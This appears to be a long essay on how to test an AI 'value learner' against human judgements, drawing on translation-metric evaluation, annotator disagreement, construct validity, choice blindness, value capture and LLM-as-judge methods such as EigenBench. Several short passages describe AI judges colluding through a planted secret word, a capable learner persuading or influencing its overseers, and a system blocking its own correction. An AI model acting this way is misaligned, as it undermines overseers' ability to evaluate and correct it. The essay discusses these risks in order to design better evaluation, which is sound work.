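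For most language pairs, the organisers used a newer scheme in which annotators mark errors by severity and then score the translation from 0% to 100%. The guidance describes 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect". Two people judged each translation. All annotators also judged a fixed set of control translations so that the organisers could tell who was reliable.

Lavie and colleagues then compared 48 automatic scoring programs with the human scores. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the best program scored 0.849 at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. The best score for choosing the better of two translations of the same passage was 0.558. A control program that received only the finished translation, without the original text or a reference, scored 0.494 on the same task. So the scoring programs were fairly good at comparing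 whole systems but hardly better than the control program at comparing individual passages.

The organisers had chosen difficult texts and many less common languages, and they don't fully understand why older reference-matching methods did better on passages than large language models. Newer programs may do better, but the 2026 results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because *Hy-MT3* (2026), a translation developer's paper, describes a different measure of passage-level agreement in that year's competition. *Hy-MT3* also compares its own automatic scorer with ten human annotators on 651 translations and finds the scorer far more consistent, which is useful in a measuring instrument but doesn't rule out the scorer making the same mistake repeatedly.

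Automatic scores may also be worse at ranking good work than at separating good work from bad. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares automatic scores with experts' error marking of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. On one text, where the translations ranged from excellent to terrible, one automatic score had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts, but that agreement came from the few catastrophic translations. On another text, where nearly all the translations were good, no automatic score had a significant correlation with the experts.

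Lavie and colleagues tested whether automatic scorers could at least catch catastrophic translations, which they defined as those the first annotator scored below 10%. Their measure combines the share of catastrophes that a program or a second annotator caught with the share of flagged translations that really were catastrophes.

| English into | Second human annotator | Best automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|
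| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

For the languages in the top three rows, many systems wrote in the wrong dialect, language or script, and the automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation let them through. The second annotator detected this much more reliably than any program. In the other three languages, the two annotators agreed poorly even about what was catastrophic. The organisers picked the alarm threshold that worked best for each program, so the programs would probably do worse in real use.

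Translation researchers have also found examples of Goodhart's law. Some developers train their systems to score well on an automatic measure, which makes it a less reliable measure of those systems' quality. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have been trained this way, the agreement between COMET-22, a popular measure, and human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with a measure that played any part in training it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned of a similar bias in the competition's automatic ranking and said that a ranking by human assessors would replace it.

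Marking errors by severity would suit a value learner, because reviewers could accept several different plans for the old man's week without naming a best one. But the usual points need changing, because if a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5, five lukewarm dinners are as bad as one missed dose of heart medicine. Some errors should fail a plan regardless of what else is in it.

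### Labels that people disagree about

AI researchers often pay people to label text, for example as sarcastic or offensive, and use the labels to train or test a system. For a long time they treated disagreement among the labellers as a failure of the labels. They measured it with agreement coefficients, of which the simplest is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

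Suppose two raters each judge 100 of the learner's care plans and each accepts 90. They both accept 82 plans and both reject 2, so they agree on 84. Two raters who each accepted 90% of plans at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each had accepted 50 plans and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.68. The low κ in the first case reflects a real problem, because of the 18 plans that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 2. When bad plans are rare, two raters can agree on most plans but seldom agree on which ones are bad.

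Correlation can also mislead because it ignores how harsh each rater is. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes three annotators whose ratings of emotional text correlated with each other at 0.17 or 0.18. The researchers first reported this as low but positive agreement. But one annotator's average rating was 2.86 and another's was 4.35, and Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences, was 0.014, where 0 means chance agreement. The annotators disagreed so much about which systems were better that their ratings could not identify a winner.

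Researchers have usually dealt with disagreement by taking a majority vote or throwing out the items people disagreed on. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) discarded the disputed items. Its annotators chose between pairs of speech transcripts and agreed unanimously on 48% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On those pairs, a score based on matching characters agreed with the annotators' choice 86% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the score works on the other half, where people disagreed.

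Other researchers now keep the disagreement between raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to predict that disagreement. In one dataset, four people rated how similar pairs of questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, a fairly neutral rating that doesn't match any of the four people's views.

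In one of the competition's tasks, systems predict the distribution of ratings. For scales like this one, the organisers score a prediction by how far, on average, its probability would have to move to match the real distribution. A system certain of a rating of 1 would be 3.25 points off, while one that predicted an even split between −2 and 4 would be 0.75 points off. In the other task, systems predict what each annotator will say.

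The 2025 results suggest that both are possible, at least for short texts. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could predict individual annotators' labels well after seeing examples of their earlier ones, and that combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the spread. Leonardelli and colleagues also report on a team that tried to get better answers by running a model several times. Averaging the answers or taking a vote reliably helped. Keeping only the answer that looked best, a method called best-of-N, didn't help, although it works well in mathematics.

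Keeping all disagreement would also keep people's mistakes. One of the competition's datasets comes from a project that tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid. If the others accept the reason for a label, it is a legitimate difference of opinion, even if none of them would have chosen it. A label whose reason nobody accepts is probably a mistake.

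A value learner could use the same method to decide whether what the old man said in the week after the burglary is a valid view of his life or a mistake. The prediction tasks are also useful because they give the learner people's actual responses to match. But predicting disagreement doesn't resolve it. If a learner correctly predicts that 60% of a town's residents will call a plan unfair, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead.

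### Psychological tests

Nobody can check an anxiety score against the anxiety itself. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test when no outside measure is good enough to serve as the standard. They proposed starting from a theory, which they called a nomological network, that links the trait to other traits and to things people can observe. Psychologists use this network to predict how test scores should relate to other measures, then collect data to test those predictions.

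In one example, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how badly their thinking suffers under electric shock, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that the test measures ambition. If a sound theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, psychologists can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety.

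Even then, Cronbach and Meehl don't conclude that the test is correct, because in their view a construct such as anxiety is "at best adopted". If a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A psychologist who changes the theory to save the test must collect new data, since otherwise psychologists could defend any test, whatever the result.

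A test can also end up more trustworthy than whatever people first checked it against. People came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now they trust the reading when the two disagree. I'm less sure this could happen with values. A thermometer reading can show that the old man is wrong about how warm the care home is, but it would be strange to use a synthesis in the same way to show that he is wrong about whether he wants to live there.

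In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists who use the term "construct validity" carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack is criticizing the practice, not the standard, but the criticism suggests that people will skip a demanding check unless it is required.

We could test a value learner's claims with the same procedure. If the learner is right that the old man values independence highly, he should refuse lifts he doesn't need, dislike other people holding his keys and want to manage his own money. His independence score should not depend much on how the learner words its questions. If the score drops whenever he sleeps badly, it may be measuring his tiredness.

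This would catch many mistaken readings, but not the one that reverses both his wants and his way of acting on them, because that reading predicts the same behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl accept that several networks can be equally defensible for a time, but say that people can validate a test publicly only if they share much the same network. If one psychologist counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence will convince one that a test measures aggression and the other that it doesn't. To validate a value learner publicly, people would likewise have to share normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

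Cronbach and Meehl also consider coaching, which resembles optimisation. An intelligence test has some validity if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and little if only the scores rise. Similarly, a learner might report that its plans are making the old man's life much better by its own measure. If he isn't eating or sleeping any better and his brother sees no change, the measure probably no longer tracks what it was meant to represent.

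Until the evidence is available, they write, the user of a test has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal [final] decisions". The test may only suggest ideas about a person, which other evidence must then confirm. Under that rule, a learner with an untested interpretation of the old man's values could propose a trial week in the care home but couldn't sell his house.

### Models that stop when nobody learns anything new

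Decision analysts build simple models to help people make hard choices, and they need a way to tell when a model is finished. Phillips (1984), in *A theory of requisite decision models*, calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people with the problem build the model with specialists, and they use any unease about its answer to improve it. The specialists also vary the model's assumptions to see what changes, which can give people new intuitions. When no new intuitions arise, the model is requisite. Phillips thinks the model represents the group's shared understanding and that building it helps to construct a new reality.

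Suppose the old man, his brother and a care manager score two options out of 100 on three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Daily carer | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.4 | 60 | 90 |
| Independence | 0.4 | 80 | 30 |
| Company | 0.2 | 40 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 64 | 62 |

The totals are almost equal, and the old man is uneasy because the model suggests that he would be lonely at home. His brother realises that nobody has asked him to visit, and offers to come on Tuesdays and Sundays. The carer's company score and total both rise to 70. The specialist then varies the weight on safety, keeping the weight on independence twice that on company. Before the brother's offer, the care home would have won if safety had a weight above 0.44, only slightly more than they had given it. Now safety would need a weight above 0.53 for the care home to win. If nobody in the room would give safety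 that much weight, and nobody has anything to add, the model is good enough to decide with, and they don't have to agree on the exact weight.

Under Phillips's definition, a model is not yet requisite if the people deciding still feel that something is missing. This standard is easy to apply, but a group can meet it too soon, since it may have no new intuitions only because it is tired or everyone in it thinks alike. The definition is a rule for when to stop working on the model, and meeting it is not evidence that the decision will turn out well.

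This approach would suit a value learner because it accepts that people partly construct their preferences while making the model. However, the learner could be far more skilled in the specialist's role than any human analyst. If it chooses which assumptions to vary and which stories to tell, it can influence which intuitions arise, and it could end objections just by being persuasive. The people affected may also be absent from the discussion. The old man can say he feels uneasy, but a model that satisfied the council might leave most of the town's residents unhappy.

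### What these practices depend on

The five fields use similar devices. Most accept a range of answers. Translation assessors grade errors by severity, and English judges demand more justification for more serious interference with rights. Someone other than the person who did the work usually checks it. Many fields also record reasons, as when a trial judge explains a ruling or an annotator explains a label. None of these devices requires true values, so designers could use them all for a value learner, though each works only under certain conditions.

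A range of acceptable answers is useful only if the people applying it have a similar idea of what is acceptable. Shared training doesn't guarantee this. Judges have studied the same law and past cases, but Rosenberg thought the cases gave little guidance on discretion. Annotators work from the same guidelines, but they barely agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic. Care managers have some shared training in judging whether an old man's week is reasonable, but nobody has been trained to judge whether a way of settling other galaxies is reasonable, and reasonable syntheses are likely to differ most there.

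Assessors can grade only the errors they can see. An annotator who reads Serbian immediately notices when a text is in the wrong script. The reviewer of a very capable learner might be more like someone who doesn't know the language and can judge only whether the text looks fluent. The learner's mistakes would then be hard to grade, and the worst might be the hardest to see.

Independent checking requires judges whom the system can't influence and who don't share its faults. When developers trained translation systems on automatic scores, the scores became less reliable measures of quality, even though no one intended to deceive. A value learner that talks to the public every day could influence the people who judge it. If other AI models judge it instead, they may have learned the same mistakes from the same data. Recorded reasons help only if they actually produced the decision, and language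 models sometimes give justifications that don't match their choices.

A mistranslated sentence usually does little harm, and a bad ruling normally harms only the parties to one case. This limited harm is partly why courts can tolerate a test that lets many doubtful rulings stand. Such a test seems much less tolerable for a system whose single decision affects everyone.

All of these fields also leave time for correction. The organisers of WMT replace their automatic ranking with a human one, psychologists can withdraw a test, and a family can try a care plan and change it. Correction is often late and incomplete. The 1999 ruling on the armed forces, for example, did not give anyone back the lost years of their career. But that correction came because a court outside the country could hear the case and the ministry could not stop it. Nobody could correct a value learner that was able to make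 its results permanent or stop people from changing it.

The learner that plans the old man's week can work under nearly all of these conditions. His care manager can understand the plan, his brother can object to it, and next week's plan can be different. A powerful learner would lack most of these conditions unless its designers limited what it could do. They could keep the stakes of each decision low and delay anything irreversible, as Cronbach and Meehl asked of an untested instrument. Shared judgement about unfamiliar choices is harder to supply, because professions develop such judgement by deciding many similar cases and seeing what happened.

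## How the criteria can be tested against human judgements

Nobody has an answer key for the old man's week, but designers can still collect people's judgements and test a value learner against them. Because there is no single correct score, they have to check many predictions, as with a psychological test. A reasonable programme has five parts.

| Test | What the designers do | Standard it tests |
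|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Keep some of a person's judgements from the learner and have it predict them | Adequacy, for familiar choices |
| Endorsement | Explain the synthesis in plain words and ask whether the person accepts it | Adequacy in the person's own eyes, and their ability to object |
| Disaster cases | Offer choices in which nearly everyone would call one option a disaster | The disaster floor |
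| Blind comparison | Have judges compare plans from rival syntheses and from people without knowing who made them | Robustness across syntheses, and the comparative standard |
| Repetition | Do it all again with other wording and another order | The procedural requirement of similar results |

The prediction test can't detect a synthesis that reverses both what the old man wants and how he acts on it. The endorsement test should, because he would object when he read that he dislikes his brother's visits. This assumes that people notice when a synthesis reverses their views.

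### Defending the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested that assumption with a magic trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate 12 moral statements in a survey on a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight terrorism.

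Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of the statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked everyone to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

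People noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of people missed at least one reversal. The missed reversals moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, so they had not been lukewarm about these statements. Almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers, 1 or 9, also went unnoticed. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than the rest. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

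So the old man might well accept a synthesis that stated the opposite of his view of visitors, and explain convincingly why the synthesis was right. Hall and colleagues warn against concluding that such people have no real attitudes, since that would mean half the Swedish population had no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest that the result may partly show a useful openness to change.

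The evidence is mixed on whether political views are just as easy to reverse. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to put them in the opposing camp, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. In an American study, *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a while. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, from Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not reported the alteration.

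Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think many people notice when their choice has been swapped but don't mention it. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, 30 times. On eight of those occasions, the computer showed the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. When the experimenters later explained what they had done and asked which pictures had changed, the total rose to 92.1%. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight had made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. People's pupils also widened at swapped pictures that they didn't mention.

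This weakens the earlier result but probably doesn't overturn it. Few of the people in the park claimed to have noticed the trick once it was explained to them. A photograph is also easier to recognise than a sentence with a word or two changed. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their experiment with black-and-white faces, the total was only 71.7%.

In an endorsement test, people's silence about a mistake in the account of their values doesn't show that they agree with it. They may have noticed the mistake but been too polite or puzzled to mention it, or they may not have noticed it. Designers can encourage people to speak up by saying beforehand that the account may contain errors and asking them to cross these out, but this won't help much if people don't notice the errors. To find out which problem they have, designers can plant a few reversed statements in the account and count how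 many of them people cross out.

Planted errors would also be useful in the ratings that developers already collect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and swapped their choices in 200 trials. Some people who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept part of the memory. People's choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin tosses would match 50%.

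### Rejecting what the machine announces

People may also react in the opposite way. Armstrong expects almost all of us to say no when an AI tells us what we really prefer, and he says it isn't clear what should happen next. The old man might therefore reject an account of his values that he would have happily written himself.

Designers could probably raise or lower the rate of endorsement just by changing who seems to be speaking. The people in the park accepted views they didn't hold because they took them for their own earlier answers, and the people Armstrong describes reject views they may well hold because a machine has announced them. Designers could test this by giving four groups of people an account of their values. Two groups would get the learner's own account, and two would get a copy with two of its claims reversed. One group in each pair would be told that the system wrote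 the account, and the other would be told nothing about the author.

| People who accept the account | System named as author | No author named |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's account | 55% | 80% |
| The same account with two claims reversed | 30% | 50% |

With a pass mark of 70%, the learner fails if the designers name the system as the account's author and passes if they don't. Neither result is much use alone, and half the people accept even the reversed account when no author is named. The gap between the rows is more useful, at 25 points in one column and 30 in the other. It shows that people are responding to what the account claims, but not that the account is the best one available, because a rival synthesis might have done better.

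Failing the repetition test is ambiguous too. People may choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so a learner whose account of someone changes with the question may be describing that person accurately. Designers should compare the changes in the account with the changes in the person's own answers. A learner can also pass the test by avoiding the subject or recommending nothing. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tested whether language models express the same values when prompts frame a controversial issue from opposite sides. Models that often refused to answer tended to avoid expressing values, while more forthcoming models risked contradicting themselves.

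Blind comparison also has a weakness, because judges see a plan but not the week that follows from it. A page full of outings may look better than a page with two quiet visits, though the old man would enjoy the visits more. The problem grows as the learner becomes more capable. Steiner gives the example of a chess plan by Garry Kasparov, which he couldn't evaluate properly even though he knows he wants to win. Where it is safe, judges should see how the week went before they decide.

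### Adopting the measure

Repeated testing may also change what people want. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who put their Fitbit step counts ahead of art and friendship, which nothing measured. They refused to go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they had not reached their daily target.

In Nguyen's definition, value capture starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. A person can fully consent to this, as when people buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, which many do.

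His main example is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools. Drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, he writes that students used to choose between schools with different missions, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most students seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that had served poor local communities fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave up their missions.

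A value learner could do this to the old man without intending to steer him. If it shows him an independence score every Sunday, he may start refusing help he would have liked because accepting it lowers the score. The learner would then do better on both tests, predicting his choices more accurately and winning his endorsement more readily, because he had become more like its account of him.

Nguyen accepts some uses of simple measures. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then drops the target if they don't feel better, is still judging it by a fuller idea of health. He also describes a subtler case, in which people keep describing their values in the old words but apply them by the new measure. An academic may still say that she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by its citations. An endorsement test would miss this, because she would accept a description of herself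 as someone who cares about truth. Designers could look for it by comparing people who have lived with the learner to similar people who haven't.

### Models that judge one another

Human judges are slow and expensive, and AI developers increasingly use language models instead. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases without correct labels. It starts with a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a "constitution", which here means a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness. Two models answer a question without seeing the criteria. A third model reads the criteria, comments on each answer separately, and then picks the one that fits better or calls a tie. It judges the answers in both orders, and if its verdicts conflict, the method records a tie.

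The method uses thousands of these verdicts to estimate T_ij, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. Each judge's shares add up to 1. The final score t_j of model j is the sum of t_i × T_ij over all the judges, so models with higher scores have more influence as judges. This is close to how PageRank works.

Suppose models A, B and C each divide their trust among the three of them. A gives 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C; B gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1; and C gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If each judge has equal weight, B beats A by 0.5 to 0.4. But all three give C only 0.1, and once the method weights C's opinion at 0.1, A beats B by 0.51 to 0.39. Weighting judges this way makes sense if a kind model is a good judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues think that is likely, but they doubt that a plain-spoken model is especially good at recognising plain speaking.

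To check the method against human judgement, the authors had seven raters, some of them authors themselves, compare answers from eight models on a constitution called Universal Kindness. Each rater judged about 50 questions on eight criteria. The distance between two judges was the total difference between their trust shares, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The authors concluded that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate one another's.

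The near-perfect match comes partly from an error in the averaging. The printed formula averages over all 49 pairings of seven people, including each person with themselves, and those seven distances are zero. Without them, the average is 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.366, so on average the people were closer to the models than to one another. Some of this difference is probably chance, because each person made only about 400 comparisons, and a model that made many more would add less random variation. People also declared many more ties than the models did, which pulls their trust shares towards equality. It would help to know how far the raters were from a judge who rated all eight models the same, since such a judge might be fairly close to everybody.

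The second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without the key, and the resulting ranking had 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a hidden ranking when there is one. But it was much worse at ranking strong models against each other than at separating them from weak ones. Among the nine best models, it got 25 of 36 pairs right, and it ranked the fourth-best model first and the third-best eighth. It got 68 of the other 69 pairs right.

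Science questions also differ from questions of value because they have right answers. Accurate models agree about chemistry for that reason, but models may agree about kindness only because they learned from similar text. The human check covers one widely shared value and seven people, so it doesn't show that the method would match human judgements about other values, such as conservatism, for which *EigenBench* also provides criteria. Neither check tests the criteria themselves. If designers wrote the old man's synthesis out as a constitution, *EigenBench* could measure how well a learner's plans fit it, but not whether the constitution describes him.

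The robustness results are useful for designers who want to use AI judges anyway. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and the choice of version made little difference to the scores. Changing the questions mattered more. On kindness, GPT 4.1 scored slightly above Grok 4 with questions from Reddit (1478 to 1468) but far below it with questions that volunteers had put to a chatbot (1403 to 1559). Separate comments on each answer reduced the share of pairs for which one small model picked whichever answer came first, in both orders, from 42% to 24%.

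The authors also tried to cheat by telling some models to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added more of these models, the models' scores rose rapidly. A group of AI judges with a shared fault could distort a test in a similar way without anyone planning it. Models' ratings of themselves were also unreliable. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness and came sixth of eight, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest mark and came third.

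Newer work of this kind has mostly added human checks. *MedConstBench* (2026) has several models score answers to medical dilemmas under written ethical principles. On 100 items, the combined scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human annotators, compared with 0.59 for a single model judge. The judges agreed least about justice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) had 51 people rate how strongly answers expressed particular values. Tailoring answers to a profile raised the ratings of the intended values by 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 6 and left other values about the same. Few people would notice a change that small in a single answer, and the raters judged which values an answer expressed, not whether the user held them.

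*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) has the same group of models write the tasks, answer them and judge the answers. It describes its scores as relative to the group and not a replacement for human adjudication. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict others' answers, and reports that this resists deception by stronger models. The method seems less promising for values, since a prejudice shared by all the models would help them predict one another's answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares nine human annotators with two automated judges, which each scored 300 answers three times. As the title implies, a judge that scores consistently may still be a poor guide to what people think.

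### How many clean trials are enough

The disaster test looks easier to interpret, because people largely agree about which cases belong in it. Its limit is arithmetical. If a learner causes a disaster with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the designers can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

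(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. To rule out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000, designers need 30,000 cases without a disaster. If they see one disaster, they need about 47,000 cases in all.

Such a test also fails many good learners. A learner with a true disaster rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a disaster. If the people checking the results recognise only 80% of disasters, the designers need 37,500 cases with no reported disaster to support the same claim.

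Rewording 300 situations a hundred times each is easier than writing 30,000 separate cases, but it gives far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. A learner that handles one version properly will usually handle the other 99.

The bound also covers only cases like those in the test. Suppose nobody thought to test a kind of situation that makes up 1% of real use, and the learner causes a disaster in 5% of those situations. That alone would produce 5 disasters in every 10,000 cases, five times the rate the designers thought they had ruled out. Designers should also search for cases that make the learner fail, but a search doesn't give them a failure rate. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a finite set of behavioural tests, scored by imperfect judges, can't establish which values produce the behaviour.

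### A plan for one home-care agency

Suppose an agency looks after 300 people in their own homes and wants a learner to draft each client's weekly timetable, which sets out which carers come and when, what is for lunch and whether there is an outing. The learner can't change medicines, spend savings or move anyone. Before testing begins, the agency writes down its pass marks and gives them to an outsider.

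| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Prediction | At least halfway from a simple guess to the best score possible |
| Endorsement | Clients cross out at most 15% of the learner's statements; the test is void if they catch fewer than 60% of the planted reversals |
| Disaster cases | None in 3,000 simulated weeks |
| Blind comparison | No more than 5 points behind the care managers, even at the pessimistic end of the range |
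| Repetition | Rewording changes at most 5 points more of the timetable than asking the same questions twice |

For the prediction test, each client chooses between two versions of a week 40 times, and the learner sees 30 of the choices. Two weeks later, clients answer some of the same questions again. If they give the same answer 82% of the time, even a perfect account of their usual preferences would predict only about 90% of their answers. If guessing the most popular answer is right 66% of the time, the pass mark is 78%, halfway between the two. The agency can't know these figures in advance, but it can fix the rule for setting the pass mark.

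In the endorsement test, each client gets ten of the learner's statements about what matters in their week, two of which the agency has reversed. The agency tells clients that the page contains mistakes, but not who wrote it. A client who crosses out every statement will catch the reversals but also reject the eight that the agency left unchanged. If a client crosses out nothing, the test is void. Afterwards the agency tells every client which statements it reversed, because a person who has just defended an altered view might otherwise keep it.

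The agency asks 100 clients, relatives and carers about a long list of possible disasters, and keeps those that at least 95 of them call a disaster. Leaving a diabetic client without food would presumably qualify, and so would sending back a carer whom a client has accused of theft. Testing the learner for 3,000 weeks without a disaster rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 weeks. At that rate, there would still be 13 disasters a year among 250 clients, so a care manager signs every timetable. If the managers catch nine in ten, the expected number falls to about 1.3. Without the managers, the agency would need 39,000 weeks without a disaster to rule out a rate above about one a year.

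For the blind comparison, care managers from another agency judge eight weeks of timetables for each client, four by the learner and four by the client's own manager, all on the same form. That gives 1,200 of each, slightly more than a 5-point margin requires if about 80% are acceptable. However, the four weeks for each client are not fully independent. The judges also see timetables from two rival syntheses, one built from what clients say and one from their past choices. If one does more than 10 points worse than the other, the choice of method matters and the agency has to justify it. In the repetition test, a blank entry in the timetable counts as a change.

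A learner with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 59% chance of passing all five, if the results are independent. The agency could allow one retry with fresh cases on every test except the disaster cases, which raises the chance of passing all five to 86%. But a retry also raises a bad learner's chance of passing one of those tests from, say, 20% to 36%. If a disaster occurs in the simulated weeks, the developers have to fix the learner and start again with 3,000 new weeks.

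If the learner passes, it drafts 250 clients' timetables for a year. Managers continue to write the timetables of the other 50, who are chosen at random, and nobody shows any client a score. After six months the agency repeats the prediction and endorsement tests with both groups. If the learner's clients have come to want weeks that are easier to plan or measure than those the other clients want, the managers go back to writing their timetables.
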